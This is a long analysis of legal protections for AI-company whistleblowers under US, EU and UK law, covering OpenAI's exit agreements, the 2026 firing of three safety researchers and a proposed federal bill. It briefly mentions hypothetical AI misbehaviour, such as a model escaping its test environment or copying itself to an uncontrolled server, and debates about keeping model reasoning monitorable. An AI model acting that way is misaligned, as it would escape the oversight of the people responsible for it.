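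A whistleblower would also have to choose the right official. The list in the defense version of the law, which PolicyRisk reproduces, includes members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement and officials who oversee the contract. A CAISI tester qualifies only if he fits one of those descriptions. The Commerce Department's inspector general qualifies but has probably never tested a model. Under SB 53, a disclosure to CAISI is probably protected, but it is doubtful that a disclosure to Congress is.

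A contractor's employee who suffers retaliation complains to an inspector general and can later sue in federal court. The agency can order the contractor to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. Separate rules apply to intelligence contracts, which matters if the warning concerns classified work.

Securities law can protect employees who report that their company has misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers employees of private companies, because selling shares by fraud is illegal whether or not the shares trade on a stock exchange. Employees who win a retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank can receive double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act protects only people who reported to the Securities and Exchange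 Commission (SEC) before the retaliation.

Suppose a company tells investors that it tests whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and an engineer knows that it skipped the tests for the last two models. That could be fraud if a reasonable investor would consider the tests important. A general promise to develop AI responsibly is probably too vague to count as fraud. If the company hasn't misled its investors, securities law won't protect the engineer, however dangerous the model is.

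### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports that a company has infringed the AI Act. The directive covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's SB 53 does not protect relatives, although spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

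Under the EU whistleblower directive, a whistleblower may report within the company or go straight to a competent authority, which for general-purpose models includes the European Commission's AI Office. She may go public if those reports bring no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. If her employer then punishes her, it has to prove that it had another, justified reason. The directive also shields her from liability for disclosing confidential information, including trade secrets, if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary.

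The directive covers reports of danger only when they involve a breach of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. The directive also covers breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. The gap in protection for people who report lawful dangers is therefore much smaller than in California.

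It is unclear how the AI Act applies to unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but its duty to mitigate risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission believes the duties apply throughout a model's life. A company could argue otherwise, and the Court of Justice has not settled the point.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes a healthy risk culture as one in which a company doesn't retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, whether or not the company has broken any rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. A worker probably can't sue directly over a breach of it, but she could embarrass her employer by quoting it.

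An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office as easily as one in Paris can, but European law probably won't stop an American company from firing her in California. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code won't help much either if the company broke only European rules, because it covers violations of US law.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", if the worker reasonably believes this and thinks the disclosure is in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. It covers agency workers and many contractors who do the work themselves, though not everyone who is genuinely self-employed. An employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation, and a worker who applies within seven days of being dismissed may be able to keep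 her pay until the hearing.

British law also protects a worker who reports a breach of a legal obligation, whichever country's law imposes it. It would therefore protect an engineer in Google DeepMind's London office who reported that Google had broken California's SB 53.

The law is stricter about whom she tells. Reporting to her employer is simplest. She can also go to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on an official list, if the matter falls within that body's remit and she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. UK AISI was not on the list in 2025, and ministers don't appear to have added it since. The omission is strange because UK AISI is the British body most likely to understand her report.

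She can still tell UK AISI, but she has to meet the conditions for telling an outsider. She must not be acting for personal gain, and telling UK AISI must be reasonable. Usually she must also have raised the matter with her employer already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she does. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. A cautious engineer would tell her employer in writing, wait a reasonable time, and then go to UK AISI.

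Members of Parliament are on the list for matters within another listed body's remit. The Health and Safety Executive is also on the list, for risks to the public from people's work. A dangerous model might count as such a risk, though the executive's inspectors know more about construction and chemical plants than about AI.

There are two easy ways to fix this. Ministers could add UK AISI to the list by order, without a new act of Parliament. A company could also act quickly on its own by naming UK AISI as a contact in its whistleblowing procedure. British law treats a report made under an employer's authorized procedure as a report to the employer, even if it goes to someone outside.

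### Three hard cases

Consider three people who each want to tell a government official what they know.

If an engineer finds that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run before releasing a model, her protection in California depends almost entirely on where the company made the promise. If its published framework required the test, skipping it broke SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects her. If the promise appeared only in a blog post or the voluntary White House accord, breaking it is not a violation in itself, though the company may have made a misleading statement about risk. It would help for her report to quote the exact sentence that the company broke.

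Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and the company has broken no rule. To be protected in California, she must be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold. In New York and Illinois, she needs to show only a substantial and specific danger. The company will reply that the model is secure and can't hurt anyone, so she will need an answer, such as evidence that many staff can use it or that the weights are poorly secured.

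California's whistleblower laws don't protect a contractor who finds the same capability in the same model unless he can persuade a court that he is really an employee. He might succeed if he has spent years working full-time for one company. New York's law covers him if he works for himself. It may not cover him if a testing firm employs him, because it protects reports about "the employer" and the dangerous model belongs to the firm's client.

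The table assumes that each of them works where the law applies and tells someone whom it permits.

| Law | Engineer: skipped test | Researcher: lawful danger | Contractor: same danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes, if the published framework required the test | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Only if she is a covered employee and the risk meets the threshold | No, unless he counts as an employee |
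| New York section 740 | Probably, and more clearly from January 2027 | Probably | Probably if self-employed, doubtful if a testing firm employs him |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Uncertain until 2028, when developers must follow their frameworks | Probably | Uncertain, depends on how independent he is |
| US federal contractor laws | Uncertain, needs a link to a contract or a serious danger | Uncertain, the danger may have to concern a contract | Uncertain, for the same reason |
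| US securities laws | Only if the company misled investors | No, unless it misled investors | No, unless it misled investors |
| EU directive | Probably | Uncertain before release | Uncertain before release |
| UK 1998 act | Probably | Probably | Probably, if he does the work himself |

The engineer has the best protection, though her discovery may be the least alarming, since the test might well have shown that the model was safe. The researcher, who knows that her model is dangerous, may have no protection in California.

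### Should the law protect warnings of lawful danger?

The case for doing so is that AI develops faster than legislation. Lawmakers can't forbid a danger they haven't heard about, and the people who could tell them are often the employees who found it. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a company that finds a capability like the one in the researcher's case and releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who tells the government about it, even though the government would want to know.

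Protecting only reports of broken rules can also discourage companies from making good rules. In 2025, a draft report by experts advising California's governor seemed to suggest protecting warnings of danger only if the company had violated its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 has a milder version of the same problem, because staff at a company with a cursory framework, such as xAI, have fewer promises they can report as broken than staff at a company with a detailed one.

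Critics object that "danger" is too vague to enforce, because almost any powerful technology is dangerous to someone. An employee about to be fired for poor work could claim that her model threatens the world, and a company wouldn't know which dismissals were legal.

Courts have interpreted the phrase for decades, because federal employees have similar protection. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that her force was too small to keep the public safe. In her case, a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. She won her job back in 2011, partly because she had given concrete facts, such as that two officers often patrolled a parkway that needed four.

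Judges also reject weak claims. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services* (FindLaw), a New York court held that a company's alleged failure to check applicants' immigration status did not create a substantial and specific danger. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone has described a danger that is substantial but not very specific. She would give a judge something to assess if she said that a particular model gave correct instructions in seven out of ten attempts, and that 400 employees can use it without safeguards.

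The test still fits AI poorly in one way, because the worst harms may be unlikely or several years away, and no one can calculate their probability. A judge who weighs likelihood and timing heavily could reject a warning about a 5% chance of disaster, even though a sensible government would want to hear it. British law has a similar problem, because a tribunal has read "likely" in another part of the same provision to mean more than possible.

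The vagueness probably hurts whistleblowers more than companies, because a company that misjudges the law pays damages, while an engineer may lose her career. SB 53's numerical thresholds don't solve this. An engineer can find out how often a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, but not whether a single attack would injure 45 people or 55.

Legislators could make the law clearer by also protecting reports of particular events. US agencies have already defined control incidents and near-misses, and an engineer can usually tell whether one has happened without predicting how many people it might kill. A law protecting any report of such an event to a suitable agency would have covered reports about the message boards in May, if the boards compromised the limits OpenAI had set for its agents. It would not cover reports of a dangerous capability found in an ordinary test, so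 a researcher who found one would still need the broader protection for substantial and specific danger.

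## How contracts and dismissals keep staff silent

An engineer who has a legal right to warn the government may still say nothing, because she signed contracts promising to keep the company's secrets when she was hired and may not know that the law cancels part of that promise. She also knows that the company can fire her immediately, and that a court might take years to rule that the firing was illegal.

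### What staff sign

A confidentiality agreement typically covers almost all of a company's nonpublic information. Taken literally, it would stop an engineer from telling a government tester that a model had escaped from its test environment. AI companies need these agreements, so lawmakers have mostly left them in place and made exceptions for certain reports.

The best-known exception is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's permission, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from contacting it. The rule also covers privately held companies such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because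 its exit agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. But the rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law, so it doesn't protect an engineer who wants to tell CAISI about a model's failed biological-weapons test.

California's section 1102.5 bars company rules that stop employees from reporting legal violations to the government. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, including warnings of catastrophic risk. Since 2015, Congress has kept agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. None of these rules clearly allows a California engineer outside the safety team to report a danger that breaks no law.

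A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as secrets. A former evaluator who says her old company designs its tests badly may breach the clause even if her statement is true and reveals nothing confidential. Since 2022, California has required employers who put such clauses in exit agreements to give the departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and to let her discuss workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. This exception usually won't cover a former employee who thinks her company is releasing models too fast, because what she is complaining about is usually legal.

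Equity gives a company power over staff even if no contract mentions silence. An engineer might have a grant of $4 million in shares that vest, or become hers, evenly over four years. If the company fires her after two years, she loses $2 million in unvested shares. She keeps the other $2 million, but in a private company she can usually sell only when the company organizes a sale, so it can keep her from selling by leaving her out of the next one. Taking away equity because of a protected disclosure is retaliation. California also forbids employers to make workers sign a release to get wages they have already earned, though it isn't clear that the unusual equity units some AI companies have issued count as wages.

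Many American employers make staff agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An arbitrator can award damages, but the hearing is closed, so officials and other employees may never learn what the company did. Congress has banned forced arbitration of whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but federal appeals courts have held that the ban doesn't cover retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank, the securities law most likely to help staff at a private AI company. California tried to stop employers from requiring arbitration agreements, but a federal appeals court struck down that law in 2023. Arbitration agreements don't bind the government, so California's attorney general can still sue a company whose staff have signed them. Staff can also still give the attorney general evidence.

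Finally, a company can sue an employee for revealing trade secrets. A federal court can order her to stop, make her pay for the harm and, if she acted maliciously, add a penalty of up to twice that sum. The main limit on these suits is the 2016 immunity for reporting suspected violations in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. A company that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreement can't collect the penalty or its legal fees from an employee who signed it.

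The immunity still leaves her with some risk, because it doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence, and she may have to prove that she qualifies. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the insurer Unum's suit against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because the employee hadn't yet established facts that would entitle him to immunity. Even a suit that the company loses can leave its former employee with a year of worry and legal bills.

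### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticize it or reveal that he had made the promise. He refused, even though this could cost him vested equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in May that he had given up the equity so that he could criticize OpenAI in future.

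The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Piper also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign long and complicated exit papers.

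Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI released former staff from the clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. It also said it would not cancel vested equity, so Kokotajlo could keep his. Altman's claim that OpenAI had never carried out the threat may well be true, but the threat could still silence anyone who signed. If officials had asked a former employee why she left, she might have politely avoided the question, and they would have had no way of knowing that a candid answer could cost her $2 million.

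On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
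2. Set up an anonymous process through which staff can take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with the right expertise.
3. Support a culture in which staff can raise concerns with the public and those same bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

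In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC had already fined other companies for agreements like those alleged. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the company for records in August. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any outcome.

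Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use such clauses in ways that discourage people from raising these concerns publicly.

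### What the companies promise now

OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and recognizes their right to report to government agencies. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy lets staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the official responsible for it, with a way to escalate reports to the board. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentions protection for staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, a much narrower protection, since few dangers found in testing are imminent. Google relies mainly on a general code of conduct that forbids retaliation. SB 53 now requires the large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, whatever their own policies provide.

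Of the requests in the 2024 letter, the companies have done the most to meet the first. Their anonymous channels partly meet the second, but they send reports to the company rather than to regulators or an independent organization. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth. Their reluctance is understandable, because the employee would probably decide when the other processes had failed.

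The policies differ most on conversations with outside safety researchers. Anthropic invites staff to share information with METR, except about model architectures, which it thinks carry a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with staff the company has approved. An engineer might therefore get into trouble at OpenAI for a conversation that Anthropic would encourage.

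### Dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies were inadequate. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

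Two and a half years later, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers over outside contacts. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the breach and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped develop the idea of "pacing" AI, which more than a thousand employees endorsed in July.

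The dispute grew out of how AI models reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of bad intentions. Newer designs may reason with fewer written steps, which could make them more capable but harder to monitor. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he removed company secrets from it and shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

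On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began to investigate the leak. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings later that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. The news broke on 1 October, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives that as the date of the dismissals.

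The researchers explained their side in an open letter posted on 8 October, and OpenAI replied with its own account the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. OpenAI gave further details to the Journal and to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
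|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for safety advocacy or work with outsiders |
| Outside contacts | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | They stayed within their jobs and shared nothing confidential |
| Signal | It was not an approved tool, but was not the sole reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" |
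| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened one message by mistake and reported it at once |
| The Information's story | OpenAI investigated it as a leak | They were not the source, and Greenblatt also denies it |

Neither side disputes that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, or that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. Wang says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which were to admit outside safety auditors, keep models monitorable, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside experts. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observed that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

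OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm it did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also claims to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, but has not said what it was. It says it keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason for not publishing the details but a weaker one for withholding them from the people it fired, who say they never received a written explanation. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly, but a company lawyer would probably advise against that because the letter could end up in court.

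The evidence fits more than one explanation for the firings. While working at OpenAI, Korbak had publicly said he was unhappy with much of what it did, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. OpenAI had tolerated this, which is some evidence against the idea that it fired them for speaking out. But it fired three of its most outspoken safety researchers at once, shortly after a press story about the problem two of them were raising. They may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in quieter employees. An investigator could test this by comparing how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal or discussed their work with outsiders.

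A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose some of the answers. The researchers were probably covered employees under SB 53, which can protect complaints to managers. But they would have to argue that harder-to-monitor models posed a danger as large as SB 53 requires, or that OpenAI had broken a law. If they also showed that a protected complaint contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would bear SB 53's heavy burden of proof. No such suit appears to be public, and if the researchers had agreed to arbitration, an arbitrator might hear the case in private.

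### What happened afterwards

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in that claim, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the claim is plausible, because staff don't know what the three did and so can't tell how to avoid doing the same. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI announced rules for its four assessors in November, but doesn't seem to have published general rules for staff.

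On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they sent 11 sets of questions, asking, among other things, what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers couldn't compel one, but Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain control of both chambers of Congress, and with it subpoena power, on 3 January 2027.

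In the same letter, the lawmakers cited the New York Times in writing that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

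If this account is right, two employees raised their concern through the internal route that companies prefer, and Congress learned of it from a newspaper. OpenAI has since given some evidence that their concern was sound. Constantin reports that on the day of Casar's letter, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events. Those monitors were built with the benefit of hindsight, but better monitoring might still have given OpenAI time to stop the attack.

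### Telling a private safety organization

In California, an employee who gives confidential information to a private safety organization almost certainly has no whistleblower protection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects such a disclosure and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He didn't take a position on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three employees, because he didn't know what they had shared.

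In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because the law protects employees only when they report to the people it lists. That list doesn't include journalists, METR or Redwood Research.

European rules are a little more flexible. A British worker could tell a private organization if she met the conditions for telling UK AISI, but she would have more trouble showing that her choice was reasonable, since a tribunal has to consider whom she told. A worker covered by the EU directive would normally have to argue that she was making a public disclosure and that going to the authorities had failed or would be too slow.

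There is a case for protecting these disclosures. METR and Redwood understand AI agents far better than most public bodies, and the 2024 letter asked for a process that would include such an organization. But a private researcher can't order a company to hand over its logs, and may later join another employer knowing its secrets. Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR, which works with several competing companies. Both organizations say they take confidentiality seriously, but their staff don't face the criminal penalties that deter federal officials from revealing trade secrets.

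If the company has agreed to the conversation, the employee doesn't need whistleblower law. Korbak believed he had such permission. A company can later dispute what it agreed to, so staff who work with outsiders would be wise to get the permission in writing, including which app they may use.

Someone who only wants advice about a suspected violation can speak to a lawyer under the 2016 immunity, and the lawyer can then contact the government. A safety organization could help by finding that person a lawyer before they tell the organization anything confidential.

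California's attorney general was already investigating cybersecurity risks when OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and subpoenaed the company that same week, Nolan reports. An employee with evidence that OpenAI had broken the law would have had much better protection taking it to that office than sending it to METR. There is no public sign that any of the three researchers approached a government body.

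### What companies have to lose

AI companies hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Weeks before the Journal's account of the OpenAI dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging meeting rooms at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired over an alleged leak, had warned that the company's secrets were too easy to steal.

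Even careful employees make mistakes. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1% chance per year of misjudging what is safe to share, it can expect about 50 damaging disclosures a year. An employee can strip the technical details from a document and still reveal that a new method works, which may be what a rival most wants to know. Companies also have a legal reason to be strict, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. A company that let each employee decide what to release could lose both its secrets and its legal rights over them.

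These are good arguments against letting staff send confidential documents to whomever they trust, but much weaker ones against letting them report to a small government office that stores the information securely and can punish its own people for leaking it. The company could still fire someone who gave its designs to a rival or a reporter. It would lose only the ability to keep particular dangers from the government, and companies that sign voluntary testing agreements say they don't want to do that.

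A useful report, such as one about a skipped test, usually contains few secrets. The dispute over readable reasoning is a harder case, because the model's design is both the secret and the safety problem. Even then, an engineer could report how often monitors catch a model's bad behavior under the old and new designs without describing how either design works.

A government channel would still leave some risks. Officials change jobs, and foreign spies break into government systems too. A company that sells to the military may also worry that an office that knows its secrets will use them in contract negotiations. Officials can reduce these risks by collecting as little as possible, for example by reading a sensitive document at the company instead of copying it.

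The dismissals also give officials a reason to be careful about messaging staff, even on personal phones. In California, an employer generally can't demand to see a worker's private messages, but the law makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Disappearing messages may protect the content but still look suspicious, and federal officials have to preserve records of their work anyway. An office visit or a call through a lawyer would leave less on the phone for the company to find.

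### Staff with access to classified information

Some employees of AI companies hold security clearances because they work on military or intelligence contracts. They have also signed an agreement with the government that lasts for life unless the government releases them. They can go to prison if they give classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it. Laws that protect ordinary whistleblowing or the disclosure of trade secrets don't protect them from prosecution for this, even if the information reveals a serious danger.

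More safety information may become classified as the government tests more models. Suppose a cleared engineer learns that her company submitted a weaker version of its model for the government's classified cyber benchmark. She can't simply call an aide to her senator or the tester she knows at CAISI, who may have no clearance. She also can't safely decide for herself which parts of her story are unclassified.

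Her safest route is usually an agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff can receive classified reports through secure systems. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets staff and contractors of intelligence agencies report to Congress through the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can contact the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

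The law defines an "urgent concern" in terms of intelligence activities, so a misleading NSA test fits that definition better than a dangerous model that a company uses to write its own software. A cleared employee who discovers such a model may have to rely on the ordinary laws and leave anything classified out of the report.

Her protection against retaliation is also weaker. Federal law forbids punishing employees of intelligence contractors for reporting a substantial and specific danger to the right official, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and gives employees no clear right to sue. The government can also suspend her clearance, and courts have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. Her company could then truthfully say she can no longer do her job.

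## What the proposed US federal laws would change

An engineer who warns the government about a dangerous but legal model has better protection in New York than in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA) would give engineers in both cities the same minimum federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. BillTrack50 now lists a fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, among the sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version the same day, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Neither version has passed, and some other AI bills before Congress could weaken state protections.

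### What staff could report

The US Congress' proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would cover almost anyone who pays them for work, including banks and hospitals that use AI as well as the companies that build it. California's SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out.

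The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Someone who reports one doesn't have to show that it broke a law or endangered the public. William Saunders described this sort of lapse in 2024 when he told senators that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

The definition has gaps. A lapse that exposes a two-year-old model might not count, because the technology must be state of the art at the time. If a model copied itself to a server that nobody controlled, the company could argue that no person had acquired it.

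The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation". This includes any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also includes "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The employee is protected even if she is wrong about the danger or the company's response, as long as her belief was reasonable.

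*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recommends that Congress delete the wording about failing to respond to a danger. It argues that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The paper somewhat overstates the burden, because the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief in both.

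Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and she calls an official on Tuesday. Her managers have had no time to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report. The phrase gives her a reason to tell the company first, although nothing else in the bill requires that.

One reason to keep some condition like this is that safety tests are supposed to find dangers, and without the phrase an evaluator could report every alarming result to the government while her colleagues were already fixing the problem. But the government might want those results anyway. Congress could compromise by protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger that an employee reasonably believes the company has not yet fixed.

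The current wording would work well in some cases. For example, the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach could have shown Congress the executives' answer as evidence of a failure to respond.

### Whom they could tell

An employee could report to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill would protect people who assist official investigations, including congressional ones.

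CAISI may not be on this list. It tests models but doesn't regulate anyone, and its parent agency, NIST, describes itself as non-regulatory. An engineer could argue that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which regulates exports, but she shouldn't have to risk her career on that argument. If Congress wants staff to talk to the officials who best understand what they report, it should name CAISI in the bill.

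The bill protects only "lawful" acts and, like the 2016 immunity, doesn't excuse revealing a trade secret to explain a danger that breaks no law. An engineer who does this might lose her protection. The bill also protects people only from punishment for something they did. If a company fires someone because it wrongly suspects her of calling a senator, she may have no federal claim, though California law would protect her.

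### A dismissal three weeks after a warning

Suppose the bill is law, and on 2 March 2027 an engineer tells a senator that her company has ignored a serious danger. On 23 March the company fires her, saying she used an unapproved messaging app.

She starts with a complaint to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from a 2000 law that protects airline workers, which allows 90 days to complain. She therefore has until 21 June. She must show that it is more likely than not that:

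- she reasonably believed her warning described a security vulnerability or violation of the kind the bill covers;
- the company knew or suspected that she had given the warning;
- the warning was a contributing factor in her dismissal, meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if other factors mattered more.

The three-week gap is evidence of a connection, and an email in which her manager called her disloyal would be stronger evidence. She would probably lose if the manager who fired her didn't know about the warning and wasn't influenced by anyone who did.

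If she proves her part of the case, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. It could produce a dismissal letter it drafted in February, or records showing that it fired other people for using the same app. Its case would be weaker if half her team used the app and only she was fired.

The difference between these burdens can decide the case. Suppose the judge thinks the warning played some part, but is 60% sure that the company would have fired her for using the app anyway. She would lose if she had to prove that she would have kept her job without the warning, but she would win under the bill, because 60% certainty falls short of the "clear and convincing" standard.

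The engineer wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted revenge. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court settled this for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which takes its burdens of proof from the same airline law. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as independent. UBS fired him soon afterwards. An appeals court held that he had to prove retaliatory intent, and the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An AI company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that it bore the engineer no ill will and only doubted that someone who talks to senators can keep secrets.

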